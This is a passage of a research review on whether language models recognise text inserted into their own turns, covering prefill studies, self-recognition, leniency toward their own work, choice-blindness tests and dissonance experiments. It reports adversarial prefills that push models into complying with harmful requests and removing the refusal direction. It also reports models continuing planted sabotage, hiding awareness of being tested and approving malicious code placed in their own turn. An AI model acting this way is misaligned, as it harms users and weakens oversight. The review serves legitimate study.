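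*Introspection or entropy*, an analysis of 14 open models, reaches a more sceptical conclusion. It compares how much an injection shifts models towards "yes" on the detection question and on factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat. The average difference was close to zero, although individual models showed large differences in both directions. Injections tended to make models less certain of their usual answers, so a model that firmly denied having an injected thought would shift towards "yes" even if it had detected nothing. Models were also no more likely to say "yes" when asked about the concept that had been injected than when asked about a different one.

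One objection to the analysis is that the vector stayed active while the models answered, which could distort the answer directly. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, avoided this by injecting the concept only while the model processed an earlier exchange. They then removed the vector and asked the model about the injection, so it could rely only on what remained in the cache. In the prefill experiment, too, the injection affects earlier positions and the question comes later.

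With a plain question, the injection raised the probability that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B would say "yes" only from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent. When the prompt also included a document on how models might access their earlier activations, the probability rose from 0.8 to 39.9 per cent. Qwen could also often pick the injected concept from a list of nine, getting "programming" right nearly every time but never "cats" or "bread". A general loss of certainty does not easily explain these results, and they suggest that the model retains more information about the concept than its free guesses reveal. But prompts have erratic effects, and the same document reduced Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75 to 38 per cent. Injections also shifted Qwen's answers to some confusing factual questions by up to 26 percentage points.

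*Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no successes in 400 trials. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the trials covered only two concepts and one layer, in a lower-precision version of the model. They used layer 84 of 126, whereas Lederman and Mahowald had found the most detection in the same model at layer 30.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives the most detailed account of how detection works. In Gemma3-27B, a model from Google, some features respond to injected vectors and suppress other features that would otherwise produce the answer "no". Naming the concept a vector represents relies largely on different parts of the network, in later layers. Weakening the model's learned tendency to refuse requests raised detection from 11 to 64 per cent and false alarms from zero to 7 per cent.

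That work also followed OLMo through its training. The base model and the version after supervised fine-tuning could not tell trials with an injection from those without, and the ability first appeared after DPO. But in *From Simulation to Enaction*, a closely related OLMo model already had lower entropy on its own text after supervised fine-tuning, at least in the assistant's turn. The comparison is loose because the two papers used different versions of OLMo, but it is another sign that noticing an injection and reacting to one's own text are separate abilities.

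None of these replications appears to have repeated Lindsey's question about whether a model meant to say a prefilled word. *Introspection or entropy* accepts in passing that some models use earlier activations to decide whether such a word was theirs, but it reports no test of this. Lederman and Mahowald came close when they replaced the model's "Ok" at the start of the conversation with a concept word such as "Bread", but they never asked whether the models had meant to say it. Without an injection, neither model took the word as a sign of an injected thought. When a concept was injected, seeing the word helped the models name the concept more than it helped them notice the injection.

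The closest counterpart in an open model is therefore the cache-swapping experiment with Llama-3.1-70B, which Lindsey co-authored and which can't separate the model's intention from the user's question. An independent group could now run the original prefill test on an open model and measure how likely the inserted word was before and after the injection. If the model claimed to have intended the word more often when the word was more likely, that would support the idea that it compares text with its predictions. If its claims followed the injected concept even when the probability stayed the same, the model would have to be using something other than its predictions.

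## What language models go by when asked whether a turn was theirs

With most commercial models, outside researchers can only change the text and see how the answers change. Wang and colleagues did this in experiments on trivial preferences that varied the style of an inserted passage separately from what it argued for.

### Insertions in trivial conversations

Wang and colleagues started with 1,527 two-option questions. For each model, they discarded the questions on which its answers varied, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3.

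In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues told the tested model, in a separate conversation, to argue for one of the two options. They then inserted that argument in the model's reasoning, answer or history. Because the model had written the inserted text itself, though elsewhere and on request, it should have been harder to spot than text by another writer.

After each reply, they asked the model whether someone had inserted any of its earlier text, and it had to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning first. The table shows how Opus 4.5 responded when the text argued against its usual choice. "Resisted" means its final position moved away from the inserted one.

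| Where the text went | Said "not me" | Said "not me" but did not resist | Resisted but said "me" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| The start of its answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| An earlier reply | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Opus never said "not me" about an unaltered reply, but it missed most of the altered ones. Wang and colleagues measure balanced accuracy, the average of the share of altered replies a model disowns and the share of unaltered replies it claims. Guessing gives 50 per cent, and Opus scored between 55 and 68 per cent. A model that claims every unaltered reply and disowns 35 per cent of the altered ones would score (35 + 100) / 2 = 67.5 per cent, close to Opus's upper figure.

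The other models varied widely. Sonnet 4.5 disowned 89 per cent of replies with inserted reasoning and 66 per cent of those with an inserted opening, and wrongly disowned at most 4 per cent of unaltered replies. Gemini 3 Flash wrongly disowned 7.9 per cent of its unaltered replies in the reasoning condition. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek almost never disowned a reply.

These scores depend heavily on the question. In a comparison of wordings, Opus's balanced accuracy for inserted reasoning was 72 per cent with the standard question. It rose to 86 per cent when the question explained how insertion works and listed signs to look for, and to 96 per cent when Opus could reason before answering. A question that did not mention tampering lowered its scores in every condition.

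Warning Opus about insertions before it replied also raised detection by 24 to 28 percentage points, as the Bayesian account of human agency would predict. The warning raised resistance by 17 to 45 points. But it also made Opus more likely to abandon its position when nobody had altered the conversation. In the earlier-reply condition, the rate rose from 1 to 12 per cent of cases.

### Style affects the verdict and preference affects the answer

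Across all eight models, three insertion points and two directions of argument, detection scores were almost unrelated to rates of resistance (r = 0.08), partly because four of the models hardly ever said "not me" but sometimes returned to their usual choice anyway. Detection and resistance can still be related within a model. For inserted reasoning, the published figures imply that Opus resisted in about 68 per cent of the replies it later disowned, but in only 38 per cent of the others.

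The order of events may explain this link. Opus received the question after it had finished its reply, so it could use its own change of mind as a clue. In one case it disowned its reasoning because the reasoning had leaned towards "saltwater" while the answer was "freshwater". Resistance may therefore sometimes lead to detection as well as result from it.

To separate style from opinion, Wang and colleagues had four other models rewrite the inserted passages in their own styles without changing the argument. The table gives odds ratios for the four models that detected insertions often enough to analyse. A ratio of 1 means no effect, while 4.7 would raise a detection rate of 10 per cent to about 34 per cent.

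| Model | Detection: another model's style | Detection: opposing argument | Resistance: another model's style | Resistance: opposing argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 32.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.7 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 16.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.7 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 6.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.0 | 3.7 | 0.6 | 13.5 |

In the Claude models, style mattered most for detection and the direction of the argument mattered most for resistance. The effect of style on Opus's resistance nearly disappears in an analysis that allows for differences between questions. In Gemini 3 Flash, style had no effect on detection, while the opposing argument had a large effect. The general claim that style drives detection is therefore based only on one company's models.

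The huge effect of direction on resistance also follows partly from how resistance is defined. A model with a stable preference for indie games will tend to choose them, which counts as resistance if the inserted text argues for blockbusters but not if it argues for indie games. The more informative result is that rewriting the text in another model's style had little consistent effect on resistance. The effect of rewriting on detection may be confounded, because rewriting may leave traces of its own and the tested model never did the rewriting.

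Further experiments support the distinction, at least for Claude. Opus resisted more when its preferences were more stable, but it did not detect more insertions. When Wang and colleagues gave the writer five of the tested model's normal replies to imitate, Opus's detection rates fell from 34, 35 and 9 per cent to 6, 0 and 0 per cent, while its resistance fell by less. When they tried absurd styles, Opus disowned 93 per cent of replies with passages in pirate dialect, while DeepSeek disowned none. Gemma disowned 1 per cent of replies with passages in capital letters, but 96 per cent of those in a cutesy internet style that turns "hello" into "h-hewwo". Evidently, some models that seem unable to detect insertions can do so when the difference in style is much larger.

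Opus's stated reasons are a poor guide to the evidence it used. When it could reason first and disowned a reply with inserted reasoning, it cited an odd structure 97 per cent of the time, mainly a visible tag at the start of the reasoning. But published examples of its unaltered replies contain the same tag, and it rarely disowned those. It also disowned an inserted preference for chewy gummies on the grounds that it has no taste experiences, although one of its unaltered replies praises the way a ceramic mug feels in the hands. Opus may have found these plausible reasons after reaching its verdict in some other way, as Llama may have done when it called an inserted sentence more poetic than usual.

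### Credit for success and a hidden tag

Longer conversations give more clues to authorship, but some of them have little to do with who wrote the text. Wang and colleagues collected coding sessions, office tasks and everyday chats from six models, then asked each model whether it had written the assistant's turns. With the basic question, Opus 4.5 reached a balanced accuracy of 80 per cent on coding but only 52 per cent on chats. GPT-5.2 did better on chats, at 74 per cent, than on coding, at 41 per cent.

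Changing the question could reverse the ranking of models. When the models had to reason before answering, Opus 4.5 fell from 80 to 52 per cent on coding, while Opus 4.6 rose from 54 to 78 per cent. If models had a general ability to recognize their own turns, their scores should not depend this much on the task and the wording.

Some models, notably GPT-5.2 and the Gemini models, were more likely to claim coding sessions that had succeeded. Like people's tendency to take credit for good outcomes, this is not necessarily a bias, because it can come from weighing the odds. But Gemini 2.5 Pro went well beyond that when it claimed a bug fix by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and added, "I remember the whole thinking process." Opus 4.6 made the opposite error, disowning nearly all the coding sessions, including most of the successful ones it had produced itself.

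When Wang and colleagues reloaded saved conversations, their testing software added a tag of coded data to the end of GPT-5.2's messages. The models received the tag as part of the text, but the researchers' transcript viewer did not show it. Opus 4.5 sometimes cited the tag as evidence that a message was not its own, reasoning that it would not put hidden tracking data in a reply. Removing the tags shifted its answers on chats by 24 percentage points. Its verdicts about tagged messages were often correct, but they showed only that it could spot unfamiliar formatting.

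### Models rarely object unless someone asks

In all these experiments, the question itself raises the possibility that someone else wrote the turn. To find out whether models raise it unprompted, Wang and colleagues took 198 existing conversations and replaced one of the assistant's replies, usually with another model's. They asked 14 models either to rate how likely it was that someone had inserted the reply or to continue the conversation.

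Opus 4.6 had the highest AUROC, at 0.80. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen replacement gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen original, so guessing gives 0.5. GPT-5.2 scored 0.66, and GPT-4o scored 0.43, slightly worse than guessing. But the original replies came from public collections of conversations, so the tested model had generally written neither the replacement nor the replies around it. So the task measures how well a model can pick out the reply that doesn't match the others. This doesn't require knowledge of one's own writing, and a careful human reader could do it too.

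When the models were free to continue as they wished, each mentioned tampering in less than 1 per cent of conversations. In one test, Wang and colleagues put a passage about a programming tool called LangChain into a conversation about a Holocaust denier. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a 100 per cent likelihood that someone had inserted the passage when asked about it, but when asked to carry on helping, it returned to the original subject without mentioning the passage.

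A developer who looks only for objections would therefore greatly underestimate what a model can detect. A model that doesn't object may not have detected the foreign text until someone asked about it. It may also have detected the text and continued anyway, since "please continue" is not a request to check who wrote what. We can't tell which happened from the transcripts alone.

### Disowning harmful replies

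A model may say "not me" about a harmful turn because it objects to the content. Wang and colleagues gave models records of AI agents doing things like sabotaging research, presented as the models' own earlier actions. Opus 4.5 disowned 88 per cent of them. There were no records of Opus really doing such things for comparison, so the 88 per cent figure can't be used to distinguish recognising that the actions weren't its own from disowning misconduct in general.

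Their other results suggest that objectionable content does not make an insertion easier to recognize. On questions about ethics and the model's own safety, Opus's resistance to inserted reasoning rose from 49 to 87 per cent, while its balanced accuracy fell from 67 to 53 per cent. When Opus resisted inserted text, it almost never disowned it, and instead treated it as its own mistake. When an inserted reply condemned waking a niece for school, Opus reversed the verdict and said its first answer had been "overthinking it to an absurd degree". The people who said "grey", heard "green" and corrected themselves similarly mistook the source of the error.

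In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) studied harmful replies in ten open models: Llama (3, 8 and 70 billion parameters), Qwen3 (4, 8, 14 and 32 billion) and Gemma 3 (4, 12 and 27 billion). Each model answered 1,085 harmful requests twice, once normally and once after an inserted opening that complied with the request. The researchers then asked the model Lindsey's question, whether it had meant to say that. When the opening had changed whether the model refused, models claimed an average of 25.3 per cent of the resulting replies as intended.

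To allow for models that claim everything, Nguyen and colleagues calculate a recognition gap:

gap = share of undisturbed replies claimed − share of replies with inserted openings claimed

Qwen3-14B had the largest gap, at 74.1 percentage points. It claimed 86.8 per cent of its undisturbed replies as its own and 12.7 per cent of the others. In models with 3 or 4 billion parameters, the gap was small or negative.

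The gap can't be read as a measure of how well a model recognizes its own text, because the undisturbed replies were mostly refusals and those that someone else had started were mostly harmful. A model that disowned anything harmful would have a large gap even if it couldn't tell who wrote what. A model that claims a reply someone else started is also partly right, since it wrote everything after the opening.

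The answers also changed when Nguyen and colleagues asked, "Did anyone tamper with your response?" The three largest Qwen models nearly always answered no, whether or not there had been an insertion, so their gap was zero, while Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B had gaps of 24 and 27 points. Yet Qwen3-14B had disowned most of the same replies when asked about intention. These answers need not contradict each other, because someone who makes a slip of the tongue can truthfully say that they didn't mean the word and that nobody tampered with it. They show that a model can disown a reply without attributing it to someone else.

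### What happens without the refusal mechanism

When models disowned a harmful reply, their reasons usually concerned safety or intent. For the Llama models, the most common reason was a breach of policy; for Qwen, it was a lack of intent; and for Gemma, it was a failure of safety protocols. Nguyen and colleagues therefore suspected that the models' answers depended on whatever makes them refuse harmful requests.

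Earlier research had linked refusal to a single direction in a model's activations, which separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Nguyen and colleagues edited six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters so that they could no longer use this direction, then repeated the question about intention. The recognition gap fell to within 6 points of zero in all six. In most, the gap shrank mainly because the edited model claimed more of the harmful replies, but Qwen3-32B instead claimed fewer of its undisturbed replies.

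This is good evidence that the gap depends on refusal, but it may also depend on other things. Removing a random direction also narrowed the gap in the four models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, and in Qwen3-14B it narrowed the gap about as much as removing the refusal direction did. The difference was clearest in Gemma-3-27B, where removing a random direction left a gap of about 18 points and removing the refusal direction left a gap of 2.

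A test with harmless openings unrelated to the request shows more directly whether models respond to harm or to foreign text. The Qwen models' gap was within 1 point of zero, so they apparently disowned replies only for being harmful. The two Gemma models in this test had a gap at least as large as with harmful openings, so something other than harm must have affected them, though an irrelevant opening is odd enough for any reader to notice.

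Nguyen and colleagues also fine-tuned nine of the models in three ways to claim undisturbed replies and disown those with inserted openings, then tested them on a collection of requests left out of the training. The gap on the intention question widened in every model with at least 8 billion parameters. But the training did not carry over to the tampering question, where Llama-3.1-8B's gap fell from 12.7 points to between 0 and 5.3, depending on the method. The models seem to have learned to answer one question rather than to recognize foreign text.

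Training also made most of the models more likely to comply after an inserted opening, by up to 29 percentage points. Nguyen and colleagues suggest this is because the same parameters produce the original reply and the later answer about it. Training a model to report such insertions could therefore make the model easier to manipulate with them.

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, ran a related test on four later Claude models, giving them histories in which they seemed to have begun an act of sabotage. Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7 per cent of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4 per cent, Opus 4.6 in 3 per cent and Opus 4.7 Preview in none. The institute measured prefill awareness and awareness of being tested in the same evaluation. Opus 4.7 Preview's result is hard to interpret because the model showed unusually high unprompted awareness of being tested.

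Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, which describes the company's tests of the model, also reports significant awareness of being tested that is "not always verbalized". A model can suspect a test without noticing a turn it didn't write. But if it can suspect a test without saying so, the fact that models rarely mention tampering is weak evidence that they haven't noticed it.

### Recognizing one's own work and going easy on it

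Before researchers studied insertions, they tested whether a model could recognize its own writing in someone else's message. In 2024 Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng reported that GPT-4 could recognize its own text, and that this ability was linked to a preference for that text. The same year, Tim Davidson and colleagues had models try to pick out their own answer from several and found no consistent self-recognition. They concluded that models tended to pick whichever answer they judged best, which would be another form of claiming successful work.

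A model can also prefer its own writing without recognizing it. Koki Wataoka and colleagues traced this preference to familiarity, since models gave higher scores to text that was more predictable to them, as a model's own text usually is.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether authorship affects models' ratings without asking the models about authorship. They had ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rate the correctness or risk of actions such as code changes. The same action appeared sometimes in a user's message and sometimes in the model's own turn. Models often rated it as safer or more correct when it was in their own turn. In one setting, putting a code change that followed malicious instructions in the model's own turn made the model five times as likely to approve it.

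Across the pairs of models that Khullar and colleagues compared on code, models were most lenient when rating their own work. GPT-5 separated its working code from its failing code almost perfectly when the code appeared in a user's message, with an AUROC of 0.99. Its AUROC fell to 0.92 when the code appeared in its own previous turn, mainly because it rated failing code too highly. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the same code and still scored 0.99 when the code appeared in its previous turn.

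Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference, typically less than half a point out of ten. In most of the coding tests, placing another model's work in the assistant's turn wasn't enough either. The strongest effect occurs only when the model's own text is in the assistant's turn. Inserted and sampled copies of a text produce the same activations, so the models must be responding to something in the text, such as how predictable it is. They may be more lenient towards predictable text in their own turn without classifying it as theirs.

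### Are detection and resistance like judgement and feeling?

These results support treating detection as the counterpart of a human judgement of agency, because it changes with the wording, the likelihood of another author, the style, the outcome and even stray formatting. But people can also base their judgements on a feeling of agency, and these experiments provide no evidence that models have anything equivalent.

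Resistance is a poor match for the feeling of agency. That feeling should depend on who acted, but resistance depends mostly on whether the model agrees with the text, and passages in another model's style did not reliably increase it. Resistance does resemble the feeling in that it occurs without a question and, in 40 per cent of the cases where Opus resisted, without any acknowledgement of the inserted position.

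A closer human counterpart is the comparison of desired and actual states, which lets a speaker correct a wrong word without asking who said it. In one reply, Opus reversed an inserted preference for open-plan offices and explained, "My first answer leaned toward what sounds good socially," correcting the answer while still accepting it as its own. Authorship has some bearing on resistance, since Opus resisted more when warned about insertions. But the warning also told it to refuse to be steered by text it had not written, so the increase may partly reflect Opus following that instruction.

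The leniency that Khullar and colleagues found is a better candidate for a feeling, because it is strongest for a model's own text and appears without the model being asked who wrote it. Models are also more confident after their own words, again without being asked about authorship. Either effect could reflect familiarity rather than agency, much as intentional binding may partly reflect causation. In people, the feeling normally contributes to the judgement, but in *From Simulation to Enaction*, the activation patterns that changed Llama's confidence had no effect on its answer about who wrote the text.

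## Choice blindness tests on language models

Asking a model who wrote a turn hints that someone may have tampered with the conversation, but choice blindness experiments give no such hint. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) ran these experiments on people who compare chatbot answers and on language models doing the same task.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots, people read two answers to the same message and pick the better one. Developers train a second network, called a reward model, to predict these choices, and then use its scores to train the chatbot. Language models can also compare the answers, in which case researchers call them judges.

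### Annotators who defended the answer they had rejected

Wu recruited 50 people online to compare 20 pairs of answers each and explain some of their choices. On four of the 20 trials, the page that asked for an explanation showed the rejected answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and hid the chosen one. People objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91 per cent went undetected, compared with 87 per cent in the original face experiment.

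The two figures are not directly comparable, because Johansson and colleagues counted any sign that a person had noticed something, whereas Wu counted only an explicit statement that the answer shown was not the one they had chosen. Eleven of Wu's participants objected at least once, and nine others described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards, so 40 per cent were at least partly aware of it. Participants were doing paid work online, on a form that required a written justification, so they had little reason to object even if they noticed the swap.

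Many of the choices were probably weak as well, since participants agreed with the existing labels for these pairs only 56 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance.

Of the 182 explanations that people gave without objecting, 42 (23 per cent) drew on the answer they had rejected. One person chose an answer that linked Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus, then praised the other answer for specifying how bright the object is. Another 69 explanations (38 per cent) fitted the original choice, and the remaining 71 were too vague to classify. Wu sees the 69 as evidence of implicit memory for the original choice. But people may instead have written the reason they already had without reading the page closely, as most participants in the pension study seem to have done.

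In a separate experiment, Wu randomly swapped labels in the training data of two reward models. Wu had to swap 16 per cent of the labels for the smaller model and 33 per cent for the larger one to halve the average gap between the scores of better and worse answers. Swapping 10 per cent barely affected how accurately the smaller model ranked pairs, which suggests that the usual accuracy test can miss bad labels. The experiment does not show that choice blindness produces bad labels, because Wu swapped the labels after annotators had submitted their choices.

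### Fifteen judges credited with the wrong choice

Wu gave 200 pairs of answers to fifteen language models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Each model chose an answer from each pair and gave its reasons. Wu then told the model that it had chosen the other answer ("Great, so you preferred Response A") and asked what made that response stronger. Nine of the models accepted the false description at most 1.5 per cent of the time. The other six accepted it between 4.1 and 33 per cent of the time.

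DeepSeek-V3 detected 99 of 100 false descriptions in a pilot, but Wu reproduces a case in which it accepted one. It had chosen Response B and called Response A "unhelpful and repetitive". When the user said it had chosen A, it praised A as "focused, clear, and relevant" and criticized B instead.

This may only look like confabulation, because the user had asked for arguments in favour of A, and a model can give those without any false belief about what it chose. Wu could have tested for a false belief by first asking the model which response it had picked.

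Wu reports that models accepted more false descriptions when their original preference was weak. However, a preference counted as weak if it disagreed with the human label for that pair. Agreement with a human label is a poor guide to how sure the model was.

In another condition, the user described the model's choice correctly but said that the other response was much better and that the model should reconsider. The median rate of giving in was 91.4 per cent across thirteen models; a coding error had spoiled this condition for the other two. Giving in here was not choice blindness, because the user had described the choice accurately. Changing one's mind may also be reasonable on questions that people often disagree about.

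But there is evidence that models give too much weight to disagreement. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a city. They then told it what another model had supposedly answered and how accurate that model was. Suppose a model is 80 per cent sure of its answer, and an adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence should become

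(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

so it should keep its answer. When Gemma could not see its first answer, opposing advice changed its confidence by 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule would. In this example, a change that large would reduce its confidence to about 0.37, and it would switch.

### A false description is not a swapped choice

When the annotators or other participants turned over the card or opened the next page, what they had chosen was gone, so they had to rely on memory. The judges, however, could still read their own choice and their reasons for it, and only the user's description was false.

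In the equivalent test for people, an experimenter would leave the chosen photograph in their hand and say, "So you preferred the other one." Most people would presumably object, and those who didn't might go along with it out of politeness. The rates of 91 per cent and 1.5 per cent therefore don't show that models know their own choices better than people do.

A closer match to the human experiments would replace the choice recorded in the model's own turn:

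| Design | What the experimenter changes | Where the real choice remains | What it takes to object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped photographs or answers | The item presented as chosen | In the person's memory | Remembering the choice |
| Wu's model judges | The user's description | In the transcript | Reading the earlier turn |
| A replaced turn | The recorded choice | Nowhere in the transcript | Noticing that the choice doesn't fit |

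Even replacing the model's turn would not exactly reproduce the photograph swap used in choice blindness experiments on people. Both options normally stay in the transcript, so the model can compare them again, while a person handed the wrong photograph can no longer see the one they chose.

### Text matching or self-monitoring?

Wu also tested judges whose first turn contained only a letter, with no reasons. Removing the reasons significantly raised acceptance of false descriptions in four of the fifteen models. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent. Acceptance fell in one model, and six models detected nearly every false description with or without reasons. Wu concludes in the paper's abstract that detection relies on "shallow text matching rather than genuine self-monitoring".

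That doesn't follow, because the letter was still in the transcript. A simple program that compared "B" in the model's turn with "you preferred Response A" in the user's message would have caught every false description, but DeepSeek-R1 missed about half of them. Removing the reasons must have hurt it in some other way.

Written reasons may make a model less likely to change its answer. Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, cites a study by Huang in which a worked derivation protected a correct answer against a challenge, but giving the answer alone did not. DeepSeek-R1 may have been particularly susceptible because Wu removed the reasoning it writes before answering, which left only the letter of its choice in the letter-only condition.

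The results from the six models that stayed accurate are also inconclusive. Wu suggests that these models reread the two responses, which is a more generous interpretation than the one in the abstract, but they could also have just read the recorded letter. Neither method requires access to how they made the choice, though the results don't rule out such access. The letter, a fresh comparison of the responses and any trace of the model's original prediction would usually all have favoured the same answer, so a test of self-monitoring has to make them favour different answers.

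### What happens when the record itself changes

An experimenter could test a language model for choice blindness by changing the letter in the model's turn from B to A and then saying, "Great, so you preferred Response A." A model that only checked this claim against the text would accept it. To object, a model would have to compare the responses again or use the prediction it had computed just before the letter.

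Kumaran and colleagues replaced answers in this way, though on a question of fact. They asked Gemma which of two two-digit numbers was even, a task it always got right, and put the wrong answer in its turn. In the next message, they called this Gemma's original answer and said Gemma could change it. Gemma changed the answer 74.5 per cent of the time, compared with 8.8 per cent when its turn contained its real answer.

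So Gemma was clearly not just copying what it appeared to have said, but in about a quarter of cases it kept an answer it would not have given, even though it could easily have answered the question again. These rates average over trials in which the supposed adviser agreed, disagreed or offered no answer, so advice may partly explain them. The experiment also measured only whether Gemma changed the answer, which is resistance in the terms used for prefills. Gemma may have changed a wrong answer while taking it for its own mistake.

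Preferences are a better match for the card trick because they can't be checked against a right answer. In the experiment where Wang and colleagues inserted a complete earlier reply, Claude Opus 4.5 kept the fabricated preference about two-thirds of the time and seldom said that someone else had written the reply. This is the closest result to choice blindness in a model. But the inserted replies also included arguments for the preference, so they may have persuaded Opus as well as misinformed it about its choice.

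Wang and colleagues also did not ask Opus to explain the fabricated choice, which is how the human experiments produced confabulation. Lindsey saw something like this confabulation when Opus 4.1 invented reasons for a planted word. A fuller test would replace only the letter, ask for reasons, and have raters compare the explanations without knowing which choices were real. It should also present the same altered transcript as someone else's work. If the model noticed the false choice just as often in that version, its success would not depend on the choice being its own.

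### Does it matter whose answer it was?

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether attributing an answer to another model affected how firmly Gemma held to it. In the latitude task, Gemma changed its answer 32.5 per cent of the time when the software hid its first answer, and 13.1 per cent of the time when that answer was visible. They then told Gemma that the visible answer came from a different model of similar size. Showing the answer no longer reduced the rate of change, which was 31.3 per cent when the answer was hidden and 33.2 per cent when it was visible.

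This is surprising if Gemma uses the visible answer as evidence. Gemma can work out its own earlier answer again, so seeing it adds little, while another model's answer is at least partly independent and should count for more. Kumaran and colleagues infer a drive to be consistent with oneself. A more cautious reading is that Gemma gives extra weight to an answer when the conversation presents it as Gemma's own. The odd-even task shows that a transcript can do this even when Gemma didn't write the answer.

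Ni found a different pattern in Qwen3.5-27B, which answered four-option exam questions and then received wrong advice. Showing the model its earlier correct answer, together with the reasoning, removed most of the effect of a bare wrong claim. This happened whether the text appeared in the model's own turn or the user's message quoted it as another participant's solution. Seeing its earlier answer also made the model less likely to correct a mistake. After a wrong first answer, a bare note giving the correct one fixed 80 per cent of errors when the model could not see its first answer, but only 23 per cent when it could.

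The two studies differ in models, tasks and wording. Their results may conflict because Gemma saw only a letter, which only its label could make more convincing, whereas Qwen saw an argument that was convincing regardless of who had made it. Ni's result shows that a model can stick to what is in its own turn for reasons unrelated to the turn being its own, but it doesn't rule out a smaller additional effect of ownership.

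### GPT-4o and the essays about Putin

Self-perception theory holds that people infer their attitudes from what they seem to have done. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar effect in GPT-4o using a standard procedure from cognitive dissonance research. In the human version, people write an essay that contradicts their opinion. Their opinion often moves towards the essay, mainly when they believe they chose to write it.

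GPT-4o wrote a positive or negative essay about Vladimir Putin, or an essay about the normal distribution as a control. The researchers then told it not to base its answers on the essay and had it rate Putin on four seven-point scales. In some of the main study's 900 trials, they told GPT-4o which essay to write. In others, they said it could choose freely, but that they already had more of one kind and would find the other more useful. The table gives the average ratings in standard deviations from the overall mean.

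| Essay | Without a choice | With a "free choice" |
|---|---|---|
| Positive about Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| The normal distribution | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Negative about Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

The gap between the positive and negative groups was 1.76 without a choice and 2.32 with one. Lehr and colleagues had predicted that choice would make no difference, since a machine presumably has no sense of itself as an agent. To check whether GPT-4o had persuaded itself more because it wrote better essays when it had a choice, they had Claude 3.5 rate the essays. Controlling for the ratings barely changed the result. They conclude that GPT-4o shows a functional analogue of human selfhood.

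About three-quarters of the larger gap was also present when GPT-4o had no choice, a condition in which people's attitudes usually change little. Lehr and colleagues accept that this part may be an ordinary effect of context, because a model that has just produced praise is more likely to produce more. They also stress that the effects are far larger than in people. This comparison is misleading because their measure divides the difference between groups by the variation within them, and repeated answers from one model should vary less than answers from people with different politics.

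Cummins and colleagues report in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* that GPT-4o's ratings follow the tone of an essay regardless of who wrote it. If so, most of the shift can occur without the model inferring anything from its own behaviour. This finding does not by itself explain why choice enlarged the shift, but Cummins and colleagues point out that seemingly irrelevant features of a prompt can have extreme effects on a model's answers. That is a plausible explanation here, because an offer and a command differ in much more than the freedom they give. The study used one model and one political figure, and its result would be more convincing if it had tested several wordings of each instruction.

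In *Reply to Cummins et al.*, Lehr and colleagues (2025) say they claimed only that GPT-4o mimics human dissonance, not that it is sentient, and that new data invalidate the evidence against them. The disclaimer is fair, but it leaves open what GPT-4o is mimicking. A model could have learned from human writing that people who volunteer for a cause tend to believe in it, and continue the conversation accordingly. It would then infer an attitude from apparent behaviour, without needing a drive to be consistent.

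Models don't seem to show this attitude change in every setting. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) describes simulations of three classic dissonance experiments with language-model actors, including Jack Brehm's 1956 study of how people rate items after a difficult choice between them. A minimal actor, with no built-in theory of attitude change, showed no change in any condition. This doesn't refute the GPT-4o result, because playing a character is different from answering as oneself, but it suggests that the effect depends on the set-up.

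A better test would vary both whether GPT-4o is offered a choice or given a command, and whether the essay then appears in its own turn or in a message from someone else. The wording of the offer, the command and the essay would stay the same throughout. If offering a choice increased the shift only when the essay was in GPT-4o's own turn, that would be good evidence that it infers attitudes from what it appears to have done. If the offer had the same effect in both cases, the wording of the prompt would be the more likely cause.

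## Where the analogy between people and language models breaks down

An argument for the analogy might run like this:

1. People detect their own acts by comparing a predicted result with the actual one.
2. A language model predicts each token before it arrives.
3. Those predictions stay available while the model reads later text.
4. A language model can therefore detect its own text in the same way.

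The claim that people recognize their own actions by comparing predictions with outcomes is too strong, since they tolerate small mismatches and sometimes claim acts for which they issued no command. Even if comparison is just one of the things people rely on, the analogy holds only if a model's predictions carry the same kind of information about who acted as people's predictions do.

A language model's earlier predictions are only partly available at later positions. The model builds each prediction layer by layer, and a layer at a later position can draw only on lower layers at earlier positions. Later positions therefore can't read the final probabilities, which come out of the top layer. *From Simulation to Enaction* describes patterns for the surprisal of the latest token at layer 21 of Llama's 80 layers. Any comparison behind those patterns must have used an unfinished prediction from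 lower layers or a fresh estimate of how likely the token was. The model could still have a comparator, since the brain's predictions are approximate too, but the comparison may be much cruder than the model's final probabilities.

### A prediction without a command

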